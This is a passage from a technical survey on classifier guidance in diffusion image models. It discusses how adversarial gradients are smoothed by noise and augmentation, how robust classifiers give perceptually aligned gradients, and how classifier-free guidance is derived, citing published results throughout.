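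An adversarial gradient often depends on fine detail in the loss, where a tiny change to the image has a large effect. Averaging the loss over noise blends each point with its neighbors, so narrow peaks and dips cancel while broad trends remain. For example, Sahu and colleagues used the ripple $\sin(n x_1)$ to spoil a classifier's gradient. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies this ripple by $e^{-n^2\sigma^2/2}$. For $n=100$ and $\sigma=0.1$, that factor is $e^{-50}$, which removes the ripple almost entirely.

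At $\sigma=0.01$, about 60% of the same ripple survives. The general bound also weakens, from $0.8C$ at $\sigma=1$ to $8C$ at 0.1 and $80C$ at 0.01. As $\sigma$ approaches zero at the end of sampling, a noise-trained classifier receives almost clean images and is hardly better protected than an ordinary one. This fits Dinh and colleagues' finding that late guidance mostly raised the guiding classifier's accuracy and did little for the accuracy of other networks.

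The smoothing result probably explains only part of the advantage. Averaging over noise doesn't change the slope of a linear function, and Goodfellow's explanation of adversarial examples requires only near-linearity. A shift of 0.007 in each of 150,528 pixel values has a total length of about 2.7. Even at $\sigma=1$, the bound would allow this shift to change the loss by $2.2C$, too much to rule anything out. A noise-trained classifier is also a separate network, not an exact average of a clean one. It may benefit more from having to predict labels mainly from large shapes and colors, since heavy noise hides faint patterns.

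### Low loss without the bird

Shen and colleagues tested the shortcut with ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean photographs. They used the classifier to guide an ImageNet diffusion model toward "indigo bird" and recorded the loss at every step. For comparison, they computed the loss on 100 real photographs of the class. The loss oscillated early in sampling and then dropped quickly, as their analysis predicted. It reached a low level both in a run that produced the bird and in one that did not, so a user could not have told the two runs apart from the loss alone.

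They then removed the diffusion model to see what the gradients contained. Starting from a random background, they took 1,000 gradient steps toward "cock" or "goldfinch" with different classifiers. The noise-trained classifier received a decreasing noise level as input, as it would during sampling. Its accumulated gradient resembled the bird, while that of a ResNet-50 trained on clean images was unrecognizable. A classifier trained against worst-case changes gave the most vivid picture, so noise training did not bring out everything that a gradient can show. The evidence is a few pictures for two classes, with no count of how often people recognized them.

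### Random augmentation

A clean classifier could in principle get the same smoothing during sampling, by averaging its gradient over many noisy copies of $\hat x_0$. For large images, however, Shen and colleagues judged the necessary number of copies impractical. They used random augmentation instead, which shifts, resizes, recolors or partly covers the estimated image and averages the gradient over the altered versions:

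$$g_t=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal T}\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(T(\hat x_0)\big)$$

Shifting an image by a few pixels leaves a bird recognizable but weakens a pattern that depends on precisely placed pixel changes. Such transformations vary the image in far fewer ways than pixel noise does, so a small number of them is more effective. With ten transformations, the accumulated gradient of ResNet-50 began to show the color and shape of the target. This added little computation, because the evaluator required much less than the diffusion model. With CLIP as the evaluator, a sampling step took 0.571 seconds instead of 0.541.

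To measure the effect on finished samples, Shen and colleagues added augmentation to FreeDoM, an earlier training-free method. They also added a rule that lengthens the guidance step when the gradient is weak. The table compares the original and modified versions on generated faces. Distance measures the mismatch with the requested outline map, sketch or text. Lower values are better throughout.

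| Goal | Distance, FreeDoM | Distance, modified | FID, FreeDoM | FID, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline map | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Text | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

On ImageNet with text prompts, CLIP score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. Shen and colleagues guided with one version of CLIP and judged with a larger one, so that images fitted to the first model's quirks would gain less, though the two models are still closely related. None of these figures isolates the effect of augmentation, because the new step-size rule was active in every comparison. Shen and colleagues concluded that adversarial gradients cannot be fully eliminated without further training.

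The distances in the table are weak evidence for another reason. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, point out that the FreeDoM evaluation, which Shen and colleagues followed for faces, uses the same networks to guide and judge the samples. The improvement in FID is more informative. Only two of the 17 papers that Lee and Lee surveyed on guidance methods that need no extra training reported precision and recall.

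### Staying near realistic images

Another approach is to replace the evaluator with a substitute trained to imitate its outputs. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) does this in using guidance to show what would change a classifier's decision. The substitute has smoother activation functions, and its training penalizes overconfidence and includes blended and adversarially altered images. This is meant to make the gradient more stable while keeping roughly the same decisions. The approach is consistent with the experiment by Sahu and colleagues, in which the smoother of two equally accurate classifiers was the better guide. But it requires training a new network, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

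Other methods keep the evaluator unchanged and restrict the direction in which guidance can move the image. They treat realistic images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel values. According to *TAG* (2025), a 2024 method by He and colleagues keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along this surface. It estimates the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them. *ManifoldGD* (2026) applies a similar projection to guidance that pulls samples toward typical members of a class, and warns that a strict projection can make the results too smooth. Projection also cannot help when the image that misleads the evaluator is itself realistic, because that image lies on the surface.

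Lee and Lee traced part of the problem to the quantity that the diffusion model's network predicts. Let a noisy image be $z=a\,x+(1-a)\,\varepsilon$, where $x$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ is noise and $a$ grows from 0 to 1 during sampling. A network can learn to predict the noise, the clean image or the "velocity" $v=x-\varepsilon$. Guidance always needs the clean image, and converting a noise or velocity prediction into a clean image changes the size of its error.

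| Network predicts | Estimate of the clean image | Factor on the prediction error | Factor at $a=0.05$ | Guided toy samples near the true lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | $(z-(1-a)\hat\varepsilon)/a$ | $(1-a)/a$ | 19 | 0.5% |
| Velocity | $z+(1-a)\hat v$ | $1-a$ | 0.95 | 21.5% |
| Clean image | $\hat x$ | 1 | 1 | 93.3% |

The last column comes from an experiment with data on two crossing lines in a 512-dimensional space. Lee and Lee trained three otherwise identical networks and guided each one strongly with a classifier. They counted a sample as near the lines if it fell within the distance that contains 95% of the real data, so 93.3% is almost as good as real data. Velocity prediction did much worse than clean-image prediction, although its factor is slightly smaller. Lee and Lee attribute this to the size of the original errors. Noise varies in all 512 dimensions, while the clean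 data vary along only one line at a time, so noise and velocity are harder to predict.

Large errors in the clean estimate make guidance vulnerable to adversarial gradients because the evaluator then rates an image that the denoising process isn't heading toward. Lee and Lee calculated that at $a=0.01$ an adversarial gradient is about 10,000 times more likely with noise prediction than with clean-image prediction. They got that figure by comparing upper limits and assuming that all three networks respond about equally strongly to changes in their input. Perfect networks of all three kinds would give the same clean estimate and the same gradient, so the calculation indicates where errors do the most damage, but it isn't a measured rate.

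In a test on real images, Lee and Lee steered four existing ImageNet models toward 143 bird species with one classifier and judged the results with another. They also computed FID against real photographs of the target species. When the second classifier recognized about 26.6% of each model's samples, the FID was 38.1 for DiT, which predicts noise, 34.7 for SiT, which predicts velocity, and 32.9 for JiT, which predicts clean images. The fairest comparison is between DiT and SiT because they share an architecture. JiT is larger and works directly on pixels instead of a compressed representation, which may account for some of its lead.

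PixelFlow, which also works on pixels but predicts velocity, showed overoptimization most clearly. Its species FID improved from 44.1 without classifier guidance to 36.2 at moderate strength, then worsened to 47.7 at high strength. JiT's species FID kept improving, reaching 30.6 at the strongest setting for which Lee and Lee report it.

Strong guidance raised the judging classifier's recognition rate for DiT's images to 29.6%, but many pictures of a species had the same pose and a uniform dark background. Lee and Lee interpret these as patterns that raise the classifier's scores. But DiT had the highest precision of the models, which suggests that limited variety was a bigger problem than unrealistic images.

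A second task produced a clearer failure. Lee and Lee used CLIP to push ImageNet pictures toward the style of a painting, and had a separate classifier check whether the original subject was still recognizable. With DiT, the classifier's accuracy fell from 89% without guidance to 1.5% at the strongest setting. DiT had reached a good style rating by destroying the subject. At nearly the same rating, the classifier still recognized 49.5% of JiT's pictures.

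### Guiding toward a classifier's mistakes

Some researchers use guidance to generate images that a classifier will mislabel. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues conditioned a diffusion model on one class while using a classifier's gradient to guide it toward another. For example, the model might draw a horse while the guidance favors whatever makes the classifier label the image "automobile". They used the clean-image shortcut, so the classifier didn't need training on noisy images. A second version starts from a real photograph and limits how far the result can depart from it.

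They then asked 60 people to label 200 small pictures from ten classes, and took the majority answer for each picture.

| Pictures | Classifier correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Generated without adversarial guidance | 94% | 94% |
| Real photographs altered by guidance | 2% | 94% |
| Generated with adversarial guidance | 0% | 70% |

The classifier's accuracy on the generated pictures was 0% because Kollovieh and colleagues kept only those that fooled it. People also did worse on these pictures, so the guidance had probably damaged or changed the subject in some of them. The altered photographs are the stronger result because people still recognized nearly all of them.

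The changes don't always look like noise. In one larger picture of a tiger shark, the guided version lacked a small fish that had been near the shark, and the classifier's label changed to hammerhead. With a good generator, guidance still exploits the classifier, but the changes are harder to notice than static.

Collins, French and colleagues (2025) suggest in *NatADiff* that this happens because the diffusion model pulls a sample toward realistic images while a classifier trained only on clean images pushes it toward the nearest region with the desired label. Since adversarial examples often lie imperceptibly close to real photographs, a tiny change can produce the desired label while keeping the image realistic. The sample then settles in that region without acquiring the features of the desired class.

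Their experiments with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, support this account. Ordinary guidance toward a similar but wrong class fooled the guiding ResNet-50 in 99.9% of cases. Eight other classifiers misclassified between 30% and 44% of the same images. Those rates were similar when a different network guided the model, so Stable Diffusion's pictures themselves, rather than the guide, probably caused many of these errors.

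Collins and colleagues then averaged the gradient over random transformations, much as Shen and colleagues had done. Visible features of the wrong class appeared more often, which is evidence that augmentation helps independently of any step-size rule. But averaging alone did not produce natural-looking mistakes, so they also steered the diffusion model toward a mixture of the two classes. The images still fooled the guiding classifier 99.3% of the time, and the other eight classifiers now misclassified between 45% and 72% of them.

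Some of these pictures may have no single correct label, since they deliberately combine two classes. Another reason the errors spread, according to Collins and colleagues, is that different classifiers learn the same misleading cues. For instance, networks that associate sharks with open water can all fail on a shark lying on sand. Checking with a second classifier catches exploits that depend on one network's weights, but can miss errors that both networks learned from similar photographs.

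## Robust classifiers and perceptually aligned gradients

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the worst changes to its input that an algorithm can find, rather than the random changes it would see when trained on noisy images. When Shen and colleagues generated images by following several classifiers' gradients without a diffusion model, the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier produced the most vivid pictures of birds.

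Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss close to each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\delta$ is a change to the pixels and $\epsilon$ is the maximum length of $\delta$. Training alternates between the two problems. For each image, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a step in the direction that most increases the loss, shortens $\delta$ if it is longer than $\epsilon$, and repeats this several times. An ordinary weight update then makes the correct label more probable for the altered image.

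To first order, a small input perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by $\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell$, and the largest such change for $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert$. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the length of the gradient, so it tends to remove parts of the gradient that increase the penalty without helping to separate the classes.

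### Drawing with a classifier

In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues observed that altering an image to fool a robust classifier gives the image recognizable features of the wrong class. Kaur and colleagues named this property perceptually aligned gradients (PAG).

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used this property to generate pictures without a generator. The method fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of each class and drew a starting image from it. It then used PGD to change the pixels to lower a robust ResNet-50's loss for that class, while staying within a fixed distance of the starting image. The results were recognizable animals and objects. The same classifier could also fill in missing parts of photographs and turn hand-drawn sketches into realistic-looking animals. It classified only 45% of ImageNet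 photographs correctly, which is further evidence that an evaluator's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its gradient is.

The ImageNet samples had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, the leading generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. But their FID was worse, at 36.0 compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues attributed the mismatch to their samples being essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks and so can raise the Inception Score by making Inception highly confident. This means an image can contain features that people recognize and still get a higher rating than it deserves.

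Following a robust classifier's gradient also changes only the features the classifier has learned to use. Santurkar and colleagues warned that on very simple tasks a classifier may rely on the background instead of the object, and they ran into this problem with some robust classifiers for horses and zebras. Following the gradient of a classifier that relies on the background doesn't turn a horse into a zebra, however robust the classifier is.

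Kaur and colleagues tested whether perceptually aligned gradients depend on adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which makes an existing network robust by averaging its output over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$. This is similar to the averaged loss that Shen and colleagues analyzed. If the smoothed network scores one class clearly above the others, a theorem guarantees that its prediction stays the same for every change to the image shorter than a certain length. They estimated the gradient from 20 noisy copies at each step and changed photographs by a total length of 40, which for an image of 224 by 224 pixels is about a tenth of the brightness range per pixel value. The changed images showed features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network.

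With light smoothing ($\sigma=0.25$), features of the class tended to appear scattered across the image, whereas with heavier smoothing ($\sigma=1$) a single object usually formed. Many of Kaur and colleagues' images lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes. This weakness should matter less in guidance, because the diffusion model can supply the layout.

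They had trained the underlying network on images with Gaussian noise, much as Dhariwal and Nichol trained their guidance classifier. So a guidance classifier trained on noisy images may already have partly aligned gradients.

### Logits and log probabilities

Kaur and colleagues also found that they got better pictures by raising the target class's logit than by lowering the cross-entropy loss. Logits are the raw outputs $f_1,\dots,f_C$ of a classifier with $C$ classes. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

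$$\log p(y\mid x)=f_y(x)-\log\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}$$

Guidance uses the gradient of the left-hand side, which differs from the gradient of the logit $f_y$.

The difference matters for a common argument against using ordinary classifiers as guides. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, considered adding the same arbitrary function $g(x)$ to every logit. This adds $\nabla g$ to every logit's gradient, so those gradients can take any form. But $g$ cancels in the formula above, so the probabilities, loss and accuracy stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that a single logit's gradient may reveal nothing about how a classifier distinguishes between classes, and stated that the gradient of the loss does not change.

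*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites this result as a reason to distrust ordinary classifiers as guides. It repeats the proof and extends it to classifiers trained on noisy images. But the proof shows that adding $g$ leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged at every input. For the label $y$, that loss is $-\log p(y\mid x)$. Functions that are equal everywhere have equal gradients, so adding $g$ doesn't change the guidance gradient either.

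Kawar and colleagues also argued that adversarial training removes this freedom because the attack depends on the classifier's gradients. But the attack follows the gradient of the loss, which $g$ does not affect either, so the worst-case loss near each image is the same with or without $g$.

A weaker version of the argument holds. Srinivas and Fleuret noted separately that two losses can have similar values but very different gradients. The rippled classifier described earlier is an example, though its loss changes slightly. Cross-entropy constrains the guidance gradient only loosely, and Sahu and colleagues recommend training methods that make the classifier smooth.

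Adversarial training penalizes fine ripples in a classifier's output much more heavily than ordinary training does, although it does not rule them out. Suppose a ripple raises and lowers the probability of a label by a fraction $\delta$. In the ordinary average loss, the ups and downs nearly cancel, so the ripple adds only on the order of $\delta^2$. An ideal attack moves each image to the worst point of the ripple, so the ripple adds on the order of $\delta$. For $\delta=0.01$, it adds roughly 0.0001 to the ordinary loss and 0.01 to the adversarial loss.

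Srinivas and Fleuret also proposed an explanation for why logit gradients often have visible structure. One can read each logit as the log density of images in its class, up to a constant, so its gradient is the score of a generative model implicit in the classifier. They suggested that the gradient looks meaningful when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained a classifier on small photographs from 100 classes, with an extra loss term that brought the implicit model closer to the data. The gradients became more structured, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the implicit model away from the data made the gradients less structured.

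This may be why raising logits gave Kaur and colleagues better pictures. The logit equals the log probability plus the term $\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, which in this reading is the hidden generator's log density for the image regardless of class. Raising the logit therefore also makes the image more typical. A diffusion model already does this better, so vivid pictures from logits can make a classifier seem more useful as a guide than it would be.

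### Why robust gradients show objects

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, looked for an explanation that covers several kinds of robust training. They treat realistic images as a surface, as the projection methods for guidance do. A change along the surface turns one realistic image into another, while a change off it adds something unrealistic, such as static. They propose that robust classifiers react much less to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

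For small random changes, this is the same as having a gradient that points along the surface. Let $u$ be a small Gaussian change and $u_{\text{off}}$ the part of it that leaves the surface. Since $f(x+u)-f(x)\approx u\cdot\nabla f(x)$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

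The left side compares the classifier's responses, and the right side is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that comes from its component pointing off the surface. If either side is small, the other is too.

A perfect classifier's gradient would be narrower still. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the backgrounds are unrelated to the labels. Changing the background doesn't change the correct probability, so a perfect classifier's gradient is zero there and highlights only the animal. Srinivas and colleagues proved this for perfect classifiers, assuming each image can be separated into informative and uninformative pixels.

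Robust training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, so it is less obvious why it would produce such gradients. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the penalty conflicts with classification only along the surface, where the classifier has to react to the differences between cats and dogs. Off the surface, sensitivity can fall without any loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof, but it predicts that if the penalty becomes too strong, sensitivity along the surface will fall as well and the classifier will become less accurate.

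They tested this by training classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using several robust methods at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder. As the penalty increased, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it hardly changed. With still stronger penalties, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

Srinivas and colleagues also compared the classifiers' gradients with the score from a diffusion model, using a network that estimates how similar two images look to people. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. Adversarially trained classifiers showed the same pattern on 64-pixel ImageNet images. In another test, the researchers added an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. Noise on the letter affected a robust classifier much less than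 noise on the digit, and the difference was larger than for an ordinary classifier.

These experiments suggest that the best guide is moderately robust, but they do not measure guidance itself. A classifier's gradient can resemble the full score of a class and still be wrong about the part that a guide has to add, the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$. A gradient along the surface also does not prevent realistic exploits, such as the lettering that fooled CLIP.

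### Training for aligned gradients

If robustness produces aligned gradients, do aligned gradients produce robustness? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers without any adversarial examples and added a term that rewards gradients for pointing in chosen directions:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_k,\;g(x,k)\big)\Big)$$

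Here $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $g(x,k)$ is the desired direction from image $x$ toward class $k$. In the simpler versions, $g$ points from $x$ toward a representative of the class, such as an arbitrary photograph from the class or the average of all its photographs. A more principled version subtracts the score of an unconditional diffusion model from that of a class-conditional one, which by Bayes' rule gives the gradient of $\log p(k\mid x)$.

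The robustness measurements use AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a small standard network. One setting limits the total length of the change to the image to 0.5, and the other limits the change in each pixel value to 8/255.

| Training | No attack | Total length 0.5 | 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
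| Gradients toward one photograph per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients toward the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from diffusion models | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, total length | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, per value | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training for aligned gradients made the networks more robust but considerably less accurate on unaltered images. In some settings it did better than adversarial training. On a dataset with only 5,000 training photographs, the version based on diffusion models correctly classified 66.0% of attacked images, compared with 46.0% for adversarial training against the same kind of attack. It was also more accurate on CIFAR-10 when Ganz and colleagues doubled the size of the attack to 1, at 30.4% compared with 18.8%.

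The cause of the robustness is less clear. Using one arbitrary cat photograph as the target for every "cat" gradient protected nearly half the images against the first attack, even though one photograph contains little information about how people recognize cats. The direction from $x$ toward a fixed photograph changes smoothly as $x$ changes, so training toward it may help mainly by making the classifier smoother. The better results with diffusion models suggest that the content of the gradients matters too. Ganz and colleagues, who judged alignment by eye, also found that a larger $\lambda$ gave both better-looking gradients and more robustness, but the larger $\lambda$ could have increased smoothness along with alignment.

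*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes another way to use a diffusion model in training. The method keeps adversarial training and adds a term that makes the classifier's internal features resemble those of a frozen diffusion model.

### A robust guide for a diffusion model

Kawar and colleagues put a robust classifier inside the sampling loop. A standard robust classifier would not do, because the guide has to work on noisy images, so they trained a new one with the architecture of Dhariwal and Nichol's guide. Each training step works as follows:

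1. Draw an ImageNet photograph and a noise level, and add the noise.
2. Attack the noisy image with up to seven steps of PGD, keeping the total change within a length of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.
4. Update the weights to make the correct label more probable for the resulting image.

Stopping the attack early matters because a full attack on a very noisy image can be too strong for a classifier early in training. At first, the classifier is often wrong before the attack starts, so it trains on images with only Gaussian noise. The attacks become harder as the classifier improves.

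The noise is usually much longer in total than an attack of length 0.5, but it spreads over so many directions that it moves the image less far along any one of them. For a color image of 128 by 128 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a total length of about 22, spread over 49,152 directions, and typically moves the image only about 0.1 along each. An attack can move it 0.5 along the most harmful direction. Noise typically moves the image that far along one direction only when its standard deviation reaches about 0.5. So adversarial training should help most near the end of sampling, where the noise is small and noise training gives little protection, though Kawar and colleagues did not measure how the benefit varies with the noise level.

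They then guided Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional diffusion model at 128 by 128 pixels, generating 50,000 images with each method. For each guide they used the best scale from a small search, which was 0.5 for the ordinary guide and 1 for the robust one.

| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary guide, $w=0.5$ | Robust guide, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
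| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The robust guide had the best FID and precision, but the lowest recall. Ordinary guidance lowered FID by 2.94, and switching to the robust guide lowered it by only another 0.12. The entropy-based method of Zheng and colleagues improved more on the same baseline, with the same fall in recall.

Kawar and colleagues also had people compare 200 pairs of images, one made with the robust guide and one with the ordinary guide, from the same class and random seed. People saw the class name and chose the image that was more realistic and better matched to it, or answered that the two were the same. They chose the robust guide's image in 40.4% of 5,018 answers, the ordinary guide's in 32.4%, and neither in the rest. Excluding the answers that chose neither, a majority preferred the robust guide's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary guide's in 31.5%. Agreement was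 often weak, and one image got more than 80% of those votes in only 30% of pairs. With that level of agreement, people preferred the robust guide's image in 21.5% of all pairs and the ordinary guide's in 8.5%.

These independent judges had only a modest preference, and Kawar and colleagues also show a few cases where the ordinary guide gave better lighting, color or focus.

### Robustness or stronger guidance?

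The difference in scale complicates the comparison. A higher scale usually raises precision and lowers recall, and the robust guide's results also had higher precision and lower recall than the ordinary guide's. Kawar and colleagues reported precision and recall for both guides at equal scales, which allows a fairer test.

| Scale | Precision, ordinary | Precision, robust | Recall, ordinary | Recall, robust |
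|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The robust guide had at least as high precision and recall as the ordinary guide at every scale. The same scale may not give equally strong guidance, because one classifier's gradients may be longer than the other's, so it is fairer to compare recall at the same precision. At a precision of 0.82, the robust guide's recall was 0.56, while the ordinary guide's was about 0.50, interpolated between its results at scales 1 and 2. Stronger guidance alone therefore doesn't explain the whole gain, although the differences are small. The ordinary guide's precision at scale 0.5 is 0.77 in this comparison and 0.78 in the main one, so a difference of 0.01 means little.

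The robust guide also had slightly better FID on CIFAR-10. It did better at every nonzero scale, with a best value of 7.58 compared with 7.62 for the ordinary guide. Kawar and colleagues tried 15 combinations of attack size, attack type and number of steps. At a scale of 0.25, FID ranged from 7.60 to 7.67 across these robust guides, compared with 7.65 for the ordinary guide. Among attacks limited by total length, a limit of 0.5 gave the best result and a limit of 1 was slightly worse. This fits the prediction that a guide can be too robust, but without repeated runs, such small differences could be chance.

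People in the survey preferred the robust setup, but they saw only the ordinary guide at scale 0.5 and the robust guide at scale 1, so the survey cannot separate the effect of robustness from that of guidance strength. A survey comparing both guides at the same precision would test whether people also prefer the robust gradient.

The robust classifier worked best at a guidance scale of 1, which Kawar and colleagues regarded as closer to theory. But Bayes' rule justifies that scale only for an unconditional diffusion model, and theirs already took the class as an input.

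They also argued that a robust classifier's gradients can't be adversarial to automatic measures, because the gradients show features that people recognize. The images that Santurkar and colleagues generated are evidence against this, because those images had a higher Inception Score than BigGAN's but an FID almost five times worse. The measures in both papers use Inception's features, so the precision and FID gains could still be partly adversarial.

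The ordinary guide was also trained on noisy images, so the experiment estimates what adversarial training adds to noise training. This is probably less than it would add to a classifier trained only on clean images. Kawar and colleagues noted that noise training alone can make gradients easier for people to interpret.

### Later work on stable gradients

Retraining a classifier takes a lot of compute, and some of the benefit may be possible without it. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* measures stability as the change in the gradient between neighboring noise levels, divided by the change in the image. On 64-pixel face photographs, giving an ordinary classifier the estimated clean image made its gradient more stable, though still less stable than a noise-trained classifier's. A running average that gave each new gradient a weight of 1% closed much of the remaining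 gap, especially at lower noise levels.

Averaging gradients over steps removes sudden changes of direction, but it doesn't help when the gradient points steadily toward an exploit, as it can. Adversarial training addresses that problem more directly because it penalizes the classifier's sensitivity to the most harmful direction at each image.

Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, used a robust classifier to make generated images more realistic instead of to select their class. In flow matching, the method they worked with, a network learns a velocity that carries noise to images along smooth paths. Because the network makes errors, these paths don't end exactly at the distribution of real images. Running the same network backward from real photographs gives intermediate images that, in theory, lead back to real photographs when it runs forward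 again. Bojan and colleagues trained the classifier to tell these intermediate images from those that arise in normal generation. During sampling, its gradient nudges each image toward the ones derived from real photographs.

On CIFAR-10, one correction lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five corrections lowered it to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and additional corrections did not consistently help. These results are more direct evidence for a robust guide than the argument about arbitrary gradients, which Bojan and colleagues repeat as motivation. However, FID was the only metric, and the test covers one kind of correction on small images.

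Bojan and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the score of the backward-generated images without a classifier. It reached an FID of 3.45 with one correction and 3.37 with eleven. With a second flow model, the best FIDs were 3.38 for the score network and 3.62 for the classifier. Each classifier correction also took twice as much computation, because computing the gradient required a backward pass. They therefore used only the score network in their larger ImageNet experiments.

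## Classifier-free guidance and the implicit classifier

Before Bojan and colleagues replaced a classifier with a second score estimate, Ho and Salimans had done so in guidance itself, first in a 2021 workshop paper and then in a fuller 2022 version. They wanted to avoid training an extra network on noisy images. They also suspected that classifier guidance improves FID and Inception Score only because it attacks classifiers like the one used to compute those scores, and they wanted to test this. Their method, classifier-free guidance (CFG), gets its information about the class from the diffusion model.

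### One network with two predictions

CFG needs a conditional noise prediction, which uses the label, and an unconditional one, which does not. One network can learn both through standard denoiser training, modified to replace each image's label $y$ by an empty label $\varnothing$ with a fixed probability.

On 64-pixel ImageNet, removing the label 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, while removing it half the time gave consistently worse results. Ho and Salimans concluded that the unconditional task needs only a small part of the network's capacity.

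During sampling, the network runs twice on the same noisy image, once with the label and once without. The sampler combines the two predictions and otherwise proceeds as usual:

$$\tilde\varepsilon=(1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Suppose the network estimates the noise in one pixel value as 0.5 with the label and 0.3 without it. At $w=0$ the sampler uses 0.5. At $w=3$ it uses $4\times0.5-3\times0.3=1.1$, which is well above both predictions because CFG exaggerates the difference that the label makes.

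### Deriving the formula from Bayes' rule

Rearranging the form of Bayes' rule used for classifier guidance expresses a classifier's gradient as the difference between two scores:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)-\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$$

A perfect diffusion model with noise predictions $\varepsilon^*$ would therefore supply the classifier's gradient as

$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(\varepsilon^*(x_t,t,y)-\varepsilon^*(x_t,t,\varnothing)\Big)$$

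Classifier guidance subtracts $w\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times the classifier's gradient from the conditional noise estimate. The square roots cancel, which leaves the CFG formula. The classifier in this derivation is implicit, meaning that the ratio of the conditional and unconditional densities defines it and no network is trained to output its probabilities.

Ho and Salimans recognized that such a classifier might not be a useful guide. They cited earlier work in which classifiers derived from generative models generally did worse than classifiers trained directly, even when the generative model had exactly the right form for the data.

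### Why the learned difference may not be a gradient

A real network's predictions contain errors, and nothing in ordinary training forces them to be the gradient of any function. *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (2022) gives the standard test. On a region without holes, a smooth vector field $s$ is a gradient exactly when, for every pair of inputs $i$ and $j$,

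$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_j}=\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The two-dimensional field $(-x_2,\,x_1)$ fails this test, because one derivative is $-1$ and the other is $1$. Its arrows run in circles around the origin. If they were the gradient of a height function, a walker who followed them around a circle would go uphill the whole way and still return to the starting height, which is impossible.

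The output of a trained score network is usually not an exact gradient, because of approximation errors. Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, note that most work on diffusion models does not constrain the network to produce a gradient. The difference between two such predictions is therefore not, in general, the gradient of any classifier's log probability.

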